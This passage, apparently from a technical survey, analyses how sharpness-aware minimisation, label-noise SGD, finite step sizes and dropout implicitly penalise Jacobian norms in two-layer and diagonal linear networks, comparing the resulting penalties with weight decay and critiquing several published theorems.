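Here the two penalties select similar networks, but they differ more in high dimensions. If the inputs vary equally in all d directions, the mean of J² is smallest when ||v||² = ||β||/√d, so for d = 100 the squared norm of the last layer is a tenth of its value under weight decay.

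### The same function at the same cost

More importantly, the minimum for weight decay depends on the length of β, whereas the minimum for the Jacobian penalty depends on β only through the training outputs. In regression, every interpolating solution has the same training outputs, so the Jacobian penalty has the same minimum for all of them.

In the earlier example with x = (3, 4) and y = 5, the interpolating solutions (0.6, 0.8), (0, 1.25) and (1.67, 0) have weight-decay minima of 2, 2.5 and 3.33, so weight decay favours the shortest, (0.6, 0.8). The minimum of J² is 50 for all three. Among interpolating solutions, this penalty favours a particular factorisation into W and v but no particular function.

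The Jacobian norms on the training data depend on W only through the activations Wx_i, which stay the same if W changes only in how it acts on directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. No penalty built from these norms can therefore detect such a change, whether it is the average of J² or the shifted loss that approximates 1-SAM.

The penalty can still affect the final β indirectly, through the training path. Like plain gradient descent, J-SAM never changes W⊥, the part of W perpendicular to the training inputs, which adds W⊥ᵀv to the final β. Shrinking v reduces this term and brings the final β closer to the minimum-norm solution, whereas weight decay shrinks W⊥ directly.

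When some training labels are wrong, weight decay penalises memorising them much more than learning the true classes, whereas the smallest mean of J² is about the same for both. In the toy Gaussian data of Baek and colleagues, β = (0.5, 0, ..., 0) outputs the true class, +1 or −1, on every example. Another β outputs the given label on every training example, including the 40% that are wrong. Both have f_rms = 1, so the smallest mean of J² is about 4.5 for each. The second β needs large coefficients on the noise coordinates, and a standard estimate for random matrices puts its length at about 31 or more, compared with 0.5 for the first. The weight-decay minimum is therefore 1 for the first and about 62 or more for the second. The similarity that Baek and colleagues saw between SAM and weight decay in one-layer models does not extend to this comparison.

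A penalty on training outputs can change the function when the network cannot set those outputs independently, as happens when there are more examples than input dimensions. Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi (2026) studied this penalty in *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization*, using one-layer classifiers with the logistic loss plus a convex function of each output, such as its square. The penalty makes the margins cluster around a finite value, whereas training on separable data without it pushes the outputs towards infinity and β towards the max-margin direction. For Gaussian data, or when the loss on each example is quadratic, they proved that the penalised β points along Fisher's linear discriminant, which minimises the spread of the margins relative to their mean. In simulations with heavier-tailed data, the direction of β changed abruptly once they switched the penalty on, and then depended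 little on its strength.

Their analysis treats the examples separately, whereas f_rms combines them, but part of their argument still applies. For a given average margin, both the logistic loss and f_rms are smallest when all margins are equal. A classifier that uses only the signal coordinate makes them equal if the labels are correct and that coordinate has the same size in every example. It can't do so if some labels are wrong, because the mislabelled examples have margins of the opposite sign.

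### Diagonal networks

In a diagonal network, with β_j = u_j v_j, the Jacobian penalty does distinguish between interpolating solutions. The mean of J² is the sum over features of S_jj(u_j² + v_j²), where S_jj is the average squared value of feature j. Its minimum for a given β is

2 Σ S_jj |β_j|,

a weighted ℓ1 norm. The reason for the difference is that each feature has its own pair of weights, so an activation can no longer be shared between features that produce the same output.

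On x = (3, 4) with y = 5, this norm is 30 for β = (1.67, 0), 36.4 for (0.6, 0.8) and 40 for (0, 1.25). The penalty therefore favours (1.67, 0), while weight decay, whose minimum is 2(|β₁| + |β₂|), favours (0, 1.25). Both solutions are sparse, but they use different features because the Jacobian penalty gives more weight to coefficients on large features.

Rescaling the features so that their average squares are equal removes this disagreement. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, derived the same weighted norm for the parametrisation β_j = u_j² − v_j². They proved that, for random Gaussian or ±1 inputs, minimising this norm recovers a true coefficient vector with k nonzero entries from a number of examples proportional to k log d.

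### A different kind of balance

J-SAM does not conserve WWᵀ − vvᵀ as plain gradient flow does. In matrix form, the rate of change given earlier for ||W||² − ||v||² is

−2ρ × average of (s_i/J_i)(z_i z_iᵀ − ||x_i||² vvᵀ).

With one example, let D = zzᵀ − ||x||² vvᵀ. The SGD terms leave D unchanged, and the extra terms shrink z and v at the same relative rate, ρs||x||²/J, so D decays towards zero at twice that rate. When D = 0, J is as small as it can be for a given output.

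But the decay slows as the model fits the example, because s falls towards zero. If ||x|| = 1, the output starts at 0 and J starts at 1, integrating the rate over the whole of training gives a reduction in D of only about 2.6% for ρ = 0.01. J-SAM therefore pulls towards the new balance but may not reach it. On data with conflicting labels that the model cannot fit, s stays away from zero and the pull continues.

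Weight decay shrinks all of WWᵀ − vvᵀ at a constant relative rate, regardless of how well the model fits. It therefore leads to WWᵀ = vvᵀ, while the Jacobian penalty leads to WSWᵀ = tr(S)vvᵀ.

The noise in ordinary SGD can also produce the second kind of balance. *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that gradient noise causes a steady drift along the directions in weight space that leave the loss unchanged, until the noise in the two layers balances. At a global minimum with one output, and with errors in the targets independent of the inputs, the condition for this balance is exactly WSWᵀ = tr(S)vvᵀ. With several outputs, the condition also depends on how the target errors vary between outputs, so SGD can end at a sharper solution than it started from. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with weight decay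 always gave the two layers equal norms, whereas SGD did so only for one special input distribution.

### Flat minima

For the squared loss, the average of J² is also a standard measure of sharpness. The matrix of second derivatives, or Hessian, of ½(y − f)² is

∇f ∇fᵀ + (f − y)H,

where H contains the second derivatives of f. At an exact fit, the second part is zero. The trace of ∇f ∇fᵀ is J², so the trace of the Hessian of the training loss is the mean of J². Gatmiry, Reddi and colleagues (2023), in *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization*, state this for any twice-differentiable model, with an extra factor of 2 because their loss lacks the ½. In a two-layer linear network, the equality holds away from an exact fit as well. The output is linear in each individual weight, so the diagonal entries of H, and hence its trace, are zero.

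With the logistic loss, the Hessian trace is the average of s(1 − s)J². As in the one-layer model, it can fall just because confidence rises, even while J grows, so a small Hessian trace does not imply a small Jacobian norm in classification.

In matrix recovery, flatness does help to choose the function. The task is to find a matrix M from measurements, each of which is a sum of M's entries weighted by the entries of a matrix A_i. Ding and colleagues factorise M into two layers and call an exact fit flat if it has the smallest Hessian trace of any exact fit, with each layer's contribution to the trace rescaled for its dimensions. They show that a flat fit minimises a reweighted nuclear norm, ||D₁MD₂||\*, where D₁ and D₂ come from the averages of A_iA_iᵀ and A_iᵀA_i. In one-output regression, A_i is the row vector x_iᵀ, and the corresponding formula for the trace without this rescaling reduces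 to 2 sqrt(tr(S)) f_rms.

Ding and colleagues prove that flat solutions recover a rank-r matrix exactly from Gaussian measurements, with high probability, once the number of measurements exceeds a constant times r times the matrix's larger dimension. They prove the same for measurements of the form A_i = a_i b_iᵀ with Gaussian a_i and b_i, under a mild extra condition. For matrix completion, they prove only approximate recovery and need more entries than nuclear-norm minimisation does, although their simulations suggest that recovery is exact. Flat, balanced and minimum-norm solutions coincide when the measurements reveal the whole matrix, but in general they differ.

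Gatmiry and colleagues extend the result to more layers, for measurements that nearly preserve the length of every low-rank matrix. At any depth, the exact fit with the smallest trace then has nearly the smallest nuclear norm. Without that condition, the penalty can change with depth. For example, if the only measurement is the sum of the diagonal entries of a symmetric matrix, the penalty for L layers is proportional to the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to the power 2 − 2/L. This is the nuclear norm for two layers, but it approaches the squared Euclidean length as the number of layers grows, and that does not favour low rank.

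These theorems are consistent with the finding that the penalty does not distinguish between interpolating solutions in one-output regression. A matrix with one row has rank at most one, so nearly preserving the length of every such matrix is possible only if S is close to a multiple of the identity. That requires at least as many examples as input dimensions, in which case only one β can fit the data.

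The favoured factorisation also depends on how one measures sharpness. Suppose S is the identity, d = 100 and ||β|| = 1. At an exact fit, the balanced network has a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 2, which is the minimum, but a trace of 101. The network that minimises the trace has a trace of 20 and a largest eigenvalue of 10.1. Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, proved that gradient flow from small weights ends within a constant factor of the minimum largest eigenvalue. The constant depends on the data but not on width or depth. Plain training therefore finds nearly flat solutions by that measure, but in this example the trace can remain about five times its minimum. *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2025) shows that minimising the largest eigenvalue equalises the largest singular values of the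 layers but need not balance the layers fully.

### Bounded outputs and wrong labels

If the penalty doesn't distinguish a correct rule from a memorised one, its benefit when labels are wrong must come from how training proceeds. Baek and colleagues attribute the benefit to implicit up-weighting, which depends on small outputs keeping every example's loss within a narrow range.

For K classes, where the output is a vector of K numbers with length at most C, they give the bounds

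log(1 + (K − 1)e^(−C)) and log(1 + (K − 1)e^C).

These bounds are slightly too narrow. The loss depends on differences between outputs, and the entries of an output vector of length C can differ by more than C. With K = 10 and C = 3, the printed bounds are 0.37 and 5.20. If the labelled class has output 2.85 and the other nine have −0.32, the vector has length 3 but the loss is 0.32. Reversing all the signs gives a loss of 5.36. The exact lower bound replaces C with C·sqrt(K/(K − 1)), and replacing C with √2·C gives a safe upper bound. The correction is small for ten classes and doesn't change the argument.

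A more serious gap is that J-SAM does not impose a fixed C. Doubling all the weights multiplies every output by 4 but J only by 2. If the network can fit all the labels, growing its weights can therefore always raise the margins faster than ρJ, and the shifted loss that approximates 1-SAM has no minimum at finite weights. Adding a penalty (κ/2)J² of fixed strength κ to the loss on one example makes the best margin finite. It is log((1 − κ||x||)/(κ||x||)), or about 2.9 when κ||x|| = 0.05. J-SAM's shrinkage weakens as s falls, so it can only delay the growth of the outputs unless weight decay or early stopping limits them.

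A delay might still be enough, since test accuracy peaks before the network has fitted the wrong labels. Baek and colleagues measured the ratio of the average loss on correctly labelled examples to that on mislabelled ones, and compared methods at points where the gap in training accuracy between the two groups was the same. Before that gap peaked, this ratio and the corresponding ratio of update sizes were both higher for 1-SAM and J-SAM than for SGD and L-SAM. These results match the explanation's prediction, but they don't show that the smaller outputs caused the better accuracy.

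*Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels by Clipping the Model Prediction* (2022) tests the effect of limiting the outputs directly. Wei, Zhuang and colleagues rescale any output vector longer than a threshold before computing the loss. They trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing some labels with random wrong ones. This clipping raised test accuracy, averaged over the last ten passes through the data, from 86.7% to 91.6% when 20% of the labels were wrong, and from 70.9% to 84.4% when 50% were wrong.

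Limiting the outputs can clearly help, but clipping removes gradients as well as narrowing the range of losses. Once an output vector's length exceeds the threshold, changing that length no longer affects the loss, so the gradient along the vector disappears. With two classes and outputs (a, −a), the whole gradient disappears, and a confidently misfitted example has no influence on training. Under J-SAM, such an example keeps a large gradient. Wei and colleagues also prove a bound on how much wrong labels can worsen the clipped loss. With ten classes and at least 45% of labels replaced uniformly, however, the bound exceeds the entire range of that loss, so it holds trivially and cannot explain their large gain at 50%.

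There is independent evidence that SAM makes networks less confident. Tan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that networks trained with SAM predicted probabilities that matched their actual accuracy better than those from standard training, on datasets including ImageNet-1K. Their analysis suggests that SAM implicitly spreads probability more evenly across the classes. Smaller outputs would have that effect, but the paper studied SAM as a whole and did not isolate the Jacobian term.

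## Label-noise SGD, finite steps and dropout in the same network

Ordinary training can also penalise large Jacobians, without SAM's deliberate change to the gradient. Gradient descent does so slightly because its steps are finite, and random noise in the targets sustains this effect after the network has fitted the data. Dropout leads to a related penalty that treats the hidden units differently.

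### Finite steps

The modified loss L + (η/4)||∇L||² takes only a few lines to derive. Write g for ∇L at the current weights θ. Gradient flow that starts at θ and runs for time η reaches

θ − ηg + (η²/2)(∇²L)g + terms of order η³,

where ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. The quadratic term appears because the gradient changes along the path. Gradient descent uses the gradient at θ for the whole step, so it reaches θ − ηg. Now run the flow on L + ηR instead, with R still unknown. Over the same time, the added loss moves the weights by a further −η²∇R, which cancels the quadratic term if ∇R = ½(∇²L)g. The function R = ¼||∇L||² has exactly this gradient.

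Barrett and Dherin proved this for full-batch gradient descent. On a single example with the squared loss, ∇L = (f − y)∇f, so ||∇L||² = (f − y)²J² = 2LJ², and the modified loss is

L(1 + (η/2)J²).

They tested the formula on the model f = abx, for which J² = (a² + b²)x². Every pair of weights with abx = y fits the example. Larger step sizes led to solutions with a smaller a² + b², but training becomes erratic or diverges when the steps are too large. With a strong explicit penalty on ||∇L||² and tiny steps, training ended in the flattest part of the curve of solutions.

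In the two-layer linear network, direct calculation gives the effect on the balance between the layers exactly. An SGD step on one example with residual r = f(x) − y replaces W by W − ηr v xᵀ and v by v − ηr z. Gradient flow conserves WWᵀ − vvᵀ. In a finite step the terms of order η cancel, but the difference still changes by

−η²r²(zzᵀ − ||x||² vvᵀ).

With the logistic loss, s² replaces r². To first order in η, J-SAM's extra terms change the same difference by −2ηρs/J times the same matrix. Both effects therefore push towards the balance that minimises J for a given output.

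Finite steps reduce J² only slightly if the network fits the data quickly. Take f = ab with target 1, starting from a = 2 and b = 0. Gradient flow keeps a² − b² at 4. Gradient descent with η = 0.1 multiplies it by 1 − 0.01r² at each step, but r soon becomes small, so a² − b² ends at 3.94. The final J² is 4.42, compared with 4.47 under gradient flow and a minimum of 2 among exact fits.

To first order, 1-SAM adds the penalty ρ||∇ℓ|| for each example. The finite-step penalty (η/4)||∇ℓ||² has a gradient equal to (η/2)||∇ℓ|| times the gradient of ||∇ℓ||, so a finite step on one example adds the same correction as SAM with ρ equal to half the length of the step. In the worked example with J = 3, a step size of 0.01 corresponds to ρ = 0.002 for the correct label and ρ = 0.013 for the wrong one, which is slightly above the ρ = 0.01 that Baek and colleagues used on images. SGD on single examples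 can therefore already shrink the Jacobian on misfitted examples about as much as SAM does. Larger batches reduce this effect because averaging usually shortens the gradient.

Barrett and Dherin also trained five-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5 and widths from 50 to 1,600. At the point of highest test accuracy, networks trained with larger steps had smaller gradients and were more accurate. Step size affects training in many ways, so this correlation is weak evidence for the implicit penalty. Adding an explicit penalty on ||∇L||² is a better test, and it raised the test accuracy of a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, by more than 12% on CIFAR-10.

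The result doesn't carry over to every optimiser. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) repeats the analysis for Adam and RMSProp and finds a term that involves a smoothed sum of the absolute gradient entries. The term typically hinders the reduction of that sum, but it can penalise the sum instead, depending on the settings and the stage of training.

### Noise in the targets

For SGD, each batch has its own loss and therefore its own correction. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, average the correction over random batches of k independent examples, which gives the penalty

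(η/4)(||∇L||² + V/k),

where V is the mean squared distance between a single example's gradient and the average gradient. *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* derives a related correction for SGD that goes through a finite dataset in shuffled order.

If the network fits every example exactly, all the gradients are zero and so is this penalty. Label-noise SGD prevents that by adding a fresh random number ε, with mean zero and variance σ², to the target at every step. At an exact fit, the residual is then −ε and the example's gradient is −ε∇f. Its mean squared length is σ²J², so the penalty becomes

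(ησ²/4k) × mean of J².

Averaging the corrections is a heuristic, and it hides how the weights come to move at all. At an exact fit, the noise averages to zero, so a single noisy step leaves the weights where they are on average. The effect comes from the square of the noise. In the formula for the change in WWᵀ − vvᵀ, r² averages to σ², and with k = 1 the mean change per step is

−η²σ²(WSWᵀ − tr(S)vvᵀ).

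A gradient step on the penalty changes WWᵀ − vvᵀ by the same amount to leading order, so the heuristic correctly predicts how fast this quantity changes. In the example with f = ab, noise with σ = 0.5 reduces a² − b² by at least 0.25% per step on average throughout training, so it halves within about 280 steps.

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, proved a general version. Their theorem covers models with any architecture whose derivatives up to third order are bounded, trained with the squared loss and bounded label noise. Weights with zero training error attract the training process if and only if they are a local minimum of the mean of J² among all weights with zero training error. Informally, training first brings the loss to zero and then moves slowly along the set of exact fits towards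 smaller J², over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². (Their informal description multiplies the penalty by the standard deviation of the noise, but the calculation above gives the variance.)

They illustrate the theorem with the task of recovering a 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 random measurements, using a factorisation UUᵀ that starts from the identity matrix. For such measurements, the penalty is approximately proportional to the nuclear norm of UUᵀ. Training error quickly reached zero with and without label noise. Test error took much longer to fall to zero with the noise, and stayed high without it. Unlike the results of Gunasekar and colleagues, this result did not need small initial weights, because the noise gradually removed the influence of the starting point.

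J-SAM's extra terms are −ρs∇J, whereas those from label noise are proportional to ∇J², which equals 2J∇J, so the effect of label noise gets stronger as J grows. The coefficient on ∇J² stays constant when the network fits the underlying targets, while J-SAM's coefficient, ρs, shrinks with s. Because the label-noise coefficient is constant, the final weights can be described as minimisers of J² among exact fits.

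Blanc and colleagues point out that two-valued label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each input twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ. No model can fit both copies, so the gradients never settle to zero. They suggest that other hard-to-fit data might regularise in the same way. Wrong labels in the data do not necessarily have this effect, because if a network can memorise them, the residuals disappear and so does the regularisation they cause.

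### From large first-layer weights to small ones

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) follow the two-layer linear network from its random starting weights, whereas the theorem of Blanc and colleagues describes training near an exact fit. At each step they train on one example and add σ or −σ to its target at random. The inputs are Gaussian, and some coefficient vector β* fits all the noiseless targets. The first-layer rows start with length about 1 and the last-layer weights with size about 1/√h. In a wide network trained without noise, these starting sizes lead to the lazy regime.

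Their main argument concerns one hidden unit at a time. Let w_j be the row of W that feeds unit j, and v_j its last-layer weight. The diagonal entries of the earlier formula show that ||w_j||² − v_j² changes at each step by

−η²r²(z_j² − ||x||² v_j²).

Apart from its sign, ηr z_j is the change in v_j, so η²r²z_j² is the square of that change. As long as v_j stays small, the squared length of the row w_j falls by about this amount. Label noise keeps v_j jumping back and forth near zero, which gradually shrinks the first layer. The second term has the opposite effect but is small in a wide network. At the start, with d = 10 and h = 1,000, it is typically about 1% of the first term.

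Zhang and colleagues say that a network is in the lazy regime while every row of W is within 1/√h of its starting position. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − O(1/h), all rows have left this regime by step

384 √(log h) / (σ²η²√h).

The theorem requires a width of at least order 1/√η, inputs of bounded length but sufficiently high dimension, and a β* no longer than h^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for h = 10,000. It also requires η ≤ 1/C⁹⁶ for a sufficiently large constant C. Even C = 2 would require a step size of at most about 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem supports the mechanism but gives no quantitative guidance for practical training.

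Its conclusion is also modest, because for h = 10,000, leaving the lazy regime means only that each row has moved by more than 0.01, or about 1% of its initial length. With σ = 1 and η = 10⁻⁵, the formula allows about 10¹¹ steps for this. A direct calculation from the average rate of shrinkage shows that 2 × 10⁸ steps would be enough.

In the second phase, the rows align with β*. When all the weights are small, the output is close to zero and the residual is about −β*·x. Gradient flow then follows

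dw_j/dτ = v_j β* and dv_j/dτ = β*·w_j

if the inputs have the identity as their covariance. The part of w_j along β* grows exponentially at rate ||β*||, and the part perpendicular to it stays where it is, so each row turns towards β* or its opposite. This is the same early growth that follows the plateau in Saxe and colleagues' solution.

Zhang and colleagues state that alignment takes ln(1/η)/||β*|| steps, but this count seems to lack a factor of 1/η. In that many steps, a row of length √η could change by a fraction of at most about η ln(1/η), far too little to change its direction. In a further lemma, they assume perfect alignment and prove that training then converges to within order η ln(1/η) of β*.

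The proofs do not connect the two phases. The second phase starts when every row and every last-layer weight has size at most √η, and its lemmas assume gradient descent without label noise. The closest link is a simplified model in which each v_j jumps at random among −η^(1/4), 0 and η^(1/4). In that model, the average squared row length falls to √η within 1/η² steps. For η = 10⁻⁴, this corresponds to rows of length about 0.1, while the second phase requires at most 0.01.

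The experiments support the overall account better than the theorems do. In simulations of the linear network, the rows first shrank and then aligned with β*. When Zhang and colleagues switched the label noise on and off every 5,000 steps, the rows shrank only while it was on, and the last-layer weights stopped oscillating when it was off. This is good evidence that the noise causes the shrinkage.

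They also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without weight decay or momentum, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels with random wrong ones at each step. Test accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points. The linear theory alone cannot explain this gain, because its alignment lemmas require on the order of 1/η² examples. That is far more than the number of input dimensions, so β* is the only coefficient vector that fits. Label noise then affects how the network represents β* and how it gets there, but not which function fits the data.

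### SAM near an exact fit

Zhang and colleagues repeated the simulation with SAM in place of label noise and again saw the rows shrink and then align. On 64 CIFAR-10 images, full-batch SAM also took a wide residual network out of the lazy regime, whereas under gradient descent the network stayed close to its linearised version. They conjecture that SAM and label noise share a mechanism, but they prove no theorem for SAM.

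For 1-SAM with the squared loss, a short calculation supports it. Near an exact fit, moving the weights a distance ρ along the gradient changes the output by about ρJ, so the worst nearby loss on that example is about

½ρ²J².

The average over the data is (ρ²/2) times the mean of J². This equals the label-noise penalty for single examples with σ² = 2ρ²/η, and it does not weaken when the residual reaches zero. J-SAM's shrinkage vanishes at zero residual, so the part of 1-SAM's penalty that remains depends on perturbing the residual as well as the Jacobian.

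The calculation covers 1-SAM, not the full-batch version in the image experiment. It also does not cover early training, when the residuals are still large.

### Learning the identity with two layers

With several outputs, the noise can differ between them, and its pattern then influences the layers. Arditi and colleagues studied this with a seemingly trivial task, in which a two-layer network with residual connections has to output its own input. Residual connections add each layer's input to its output. The effective layers W₁ and W₂ include these connections, so the network computes W₂W₁x. The trainable matrices are W₁ − I and W₂ − I, and setting both to zero solves the task.

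So does every other pair with W₂W₁ = I. The inputs are Gaussian with identity covariance, and the targets are y = x + ε, where the noise ε has covariance matrix C with trace d. SGD draws new examples at every step. At an exact solution, the only error left is ε. With the loss ||y − W₂W₁x||², the gradients for one example are

−2W₂ᵀε xᵀ for W₁, and −2ε(W₁x)ᵀ for W₂.

Both ||x||² and ||ε||² have mean d, so averaging the squared lengths and multiplying by η/(4k) gives the penalty

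(ηd/k) [Tr(W₁W₁ᵀ) + Tr(W₂ᵀCW₂)].

When C is the identity, this is η/k times the mean of J², summed over the outputs.

The minimum is easy to find in one noise direction at a time. Suppose the noise there has variance λ and W₁ has singular value a, so W₂ has 1/a. The contribution to the bracket is a² + λ/a², which is smallest at

a = λ^(1/4).

A direction with 16 times the noise variance therefore gets twice the singular value in the first layer and half the singular value in the second. The noise enters the first layer's gradient through W₂ᵀ, so shrinking W₂ in noisy directions reduces the penalty, and W₁ must then grow to keep the product equal to the identity. If all directions are equally noisy, every singular value is 1, and W₁ can be any rotation or reflection. A direction without noise has no finite optimum, because the penalty keeps falling as W₁ shrinks and W₂ grows.

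Experiments with d = 16 matched these predictions closely. In the most thorough test, the noise variances ranged over a factor of 100, and Arditi and colleagues trained ten networks for each of nine combinations of step size and batch size. The average relative error in the predicted W₁ᵀW₁ was between 0.005 and 0.048, whereas it would have been 0.585 if both layers had been the identity. In networks with three to five layers, the unequal singular values appeared only in the first and last layers, as predicted.

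Weight decay on the trainable matrices favours the solution with both effective layers equal to the identity, but it moves the singular values only part of the way there. For example, if the weight-decay strength is ηd/k, a direction with noise variance 4 should have a singular value of 1.31, compared with 1.41 without weight decay and 1 for the identity. Measured singular values followed the predicted compromise.

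Arditi and colleagues removed the compromise by writing each trainable matrix as a product AB of two square matrices, which leaves the set of possible functions unchanged. The gradient for A contains B as a factor, and the gradient for B contains A. Setting both A and B to zero in each layer gives the only exact solution in which the penalty and every example's gradient are zero, whatever the noise.

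In the experiments, the factored network collapsed to that solution. The trained layers' contributions to the output, relative to the size of the input and summed over the two layers, fell to 0.0016. With the direct parametrisation, they remained at 0.91 when all directions were equally noisy and 1.20 when the noise differed between directions. With ReLU activations, they were about 0.003 for the factored network and 0.80 to 0.87 for the direct one. The penalty thus depends on the network's parametrisation, as it did for diagonal networks.

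Arditi and colleagues derive the minimisers of the penalty but, as they stress, do not prove that SGD converges to them. They also report that the penalty predicts the learned layers noticeably less well when the inputs and the noise both vary unequally across directions and their principal directions differ. Smaller step sizes did not remove the discrepancy, so corrections that vanish with the step size are unlikely to explain it. The averaged penalty works well in the symmetric cases, but it does not yet predict in general where SGD ends up.

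### Dropout

Suppose that at each step dropout keeps each hidden unit with probability p, switches off the rest and divides the activations it keeps by p. Unit j then contributes v_j z_j b_j/p to the output, where b_j is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The mean of b_j/p is 1 and its variance is (1 − p)/p. The output therefore has mean f(x), and since the units drop out independently, its variance is the sum of theirs. For the squared loss without the factor ½, this gives

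mean of (y − output)² = (y − f(x))² + ((1 − p)/p) Σ v_j² z_j².

This is exact however large the weights are and however well the network fits the data. SGD with dropout is ordinary SGD on the penalised loss, with extra noise in the gradients. None of the other updates in this section has such a simple description.

The dropout penalty depends on the products v_j z_j, so multiplying row j of W by a nonzero number and dividing v_j by the same number leaves it unchanged. Dropout therefore does not favour any balance of scale between the layers. It does favour spreading the output over many units, because for a given output f the sum of the squared contributions is smallest when each of the h units contributes f/h. J² favours a particular balance of scale, but rotating the hidden units among themselves leaves it unchanged, so it does not favour spreading the output.

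Networks A and B have equal dropout penalties. If S is the identity, the average of Σ v_j² z_j² is Σ v_j² ||w_j||², which is 25 in both. A third network with v = (1, 1) and both rows of W equal to (1.5, 2) has the same β, but its average is 12.5, the smallest possible value for this β with two hidden units.

With one output and any inputs, the smallest average of Σ v_j² z_j² for a given β is βᵀSβ/h, by direct calculation. Like the smallest mean of J², it depends only on the training outputs. Minimising the loss plus this penalty multiplies the least-squares coefficients by

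h/(h + (1 − p)/p).

For p = 0.5 and 100 hidden units, this shrinks every prediction by about 1% and otherwise leaves the function alone.

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, analysed dropout in networks with several outputs, assuming that S is the identity and that the targets are y = Mx without noise. They proved that at every global minimum, all hidden units have the same product of the lengths of their incoming and outgoing weight vectors. The penalty then equals (1 − p)/p times the squared nuclear norm of the learned matrix, divided by h.

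The learned matrix keeps the singular vectors of M and subtracts the same amount from each singular value, setting to zero those that would become negative. With κ for the average of the q singular values of M that survive and μ = (1 − p)/p, the amount is

μqκ/(h + μq).

For p = 0.5 and h = 4, dropout shrinks a matrix's singular values from 4, 1 and 0.25 to 3.17, 0.17 and 0, removing the weakest mode and almost removing the second. With h = 100, the values only shrink to about 3.95, 0.95 and 0.20, so widening the hidden layer at a fixed dropout rate makes the regularisation much weaker.

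A description of the global minimum is useful only if training reaches it. Mianjy and colleagues proved that for autoencoders whose two layers share their weights, every local minimum is global if the dropout rate is low enough, and the other stationary points are saddles that SGD can escape. They have no such guarantee for layers with separate weights, but in simulations with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, dropout reached the predicted minimum, and the hidden units' weight products became equal faster at higher dropout rates.

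*On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to deeper linear networks and inputs with any S. The best convex lower bound on the dropout penalty is then a multiple of the squared nuclear norm of the product of the learned matrix and S^(1/2). With one output, that squared norm is βᵀSβ, which matches the calculation above.

The paper leaves other losses as an open question. For the logistic loss, a second-order expansion gives the approximate penalty

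½ s(1 − s) ((1 − p)/p) Σ v_j² z_j².

It is strongest on examples where the model is undecided. It nearly vanishes on examples the model gets confidently wrong, where J-SAM shrinks the weights most.

### The updates compared

The table uses the loss ½(y − f)² for regression unless it states otherwise.

| Update | Penalty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| J-SAM | ρJ, with strength s for each example | Logistic loss; exact at each step, but in general no fixed objective |
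| Gradient descent with finite steps | (η/4) × squared length of ∇L | Moderate step size; does not hold for Adam |
| Label-noise SGD | (ησ²/4k) × mean of J² | Near an exact fit; small steps, batches of k examples |
| 1-SAM near an exact fit | (ρ²/2) × mean of J² | Small ρ |
| SGD on the noisy identity task | (ηd/k) [Tr(W₁W₁ᵀ) + Tr(W₂ᵀCW₂)] | Loss without the ½; W₂W₁ = I; convergence not proved |
| Dropout | ((1 − p)/p) × mean of Σ v_j² z_j² | Loss without the ½; exact on average at any weights |

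## Sharpness-aware minimisation in diagonal linear networks

In a diagonal network, where β_j = u_j v_j, a penalty on the Jacobian norm distinguishes between interpolating solutions, so SAM can change which features the network relies on. The equations are simple enough to follow SAM throughout training, including its effect on the error and the Jacobian.

### Regression: a smaller effective starting scale

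Andriushchenko and Flammarion analysed the squared loss using the equivalent form β_j = p_j² − q_j², where every p_j and q_j starts at α. Under gradient flow, the product p_j q_j stays at α². They showed that SAM shrinks this product during training. SAM therefore reaches the solution that gradient flow would have reached from smaller initial weights, and smaller initial weights favour solutions with a small ℓ1 norm.

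The reason is easiest to see with one example and the loss ¼r², where r = f(x) − y. The gradient is r x_j p_j for p_j and −r x_j q_j for q_j. Their version of SAM does not rescale the gradient to a fixed length, so it perturbs the weights to p_j(1 + ρ r x_j) and q_j(1 − ρ r x_j). Write r̂ for the residual at the perturbed weights. Then

d(log p_j)/dτ = −r̂ x_j (1 + ρ r x_j) and d(log q_j)/dτ = r̂ x_j (1 − ρ r x_j).

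Subtracting the two equations shows that log(p_j/q_j) changes at the rate −2r̂ x_j, so the vector of these log-ratios remains a multiple of the input, as under gradient flow. Adding them shows that log(p_j q_j) changes at the rate −2ρ r r̂ x_j². For small ρ, r̂ has the same sign as r, so the product p_j q_j shrinks. Since β_j = 2 p_j q_j sinh(log(p_j/q_j)), a smaller product has the same effect on the final solution as smaller starting weights.

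The imbalance between the two layers, u_j² − v_j², equals 4p_j q_j. SAM therefore reduces this imbalance here too, as label noise does, and in a diagonal network reducing it changes the learned function.

With n examples, the effective starting scale for feature j is, up to terms of order ρ² in the exponent,

α exp(−ρ ∫ (mean of r_i x_ij)² dτ) for batch SAM,

α exp(−ρ ∫ mean of (r_i x_ij)² dτ) for 1-SAM.

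The printed theorems have extra factors of 2 and 8 in the exponents, but the loss and updates stated in the paper give the constants above. The theorems assume that steps are infinitesimal and that training ends at an exact fit.

Batch SAM averages r_i x_ij before squaring, so positive and negative terms can cancel, whereas 1-SAM squares each term before averaging. The mean of the squares is never smaller than the square of the mean, so 1-SAM reduces the scale at least as much as batch SAM for the same residuals. For Gaussian inputs with many more features than examples, Andriushchenko and Flammarion estimate informally that the exponent for 1-SAM is about n times as large as for batch SAM.

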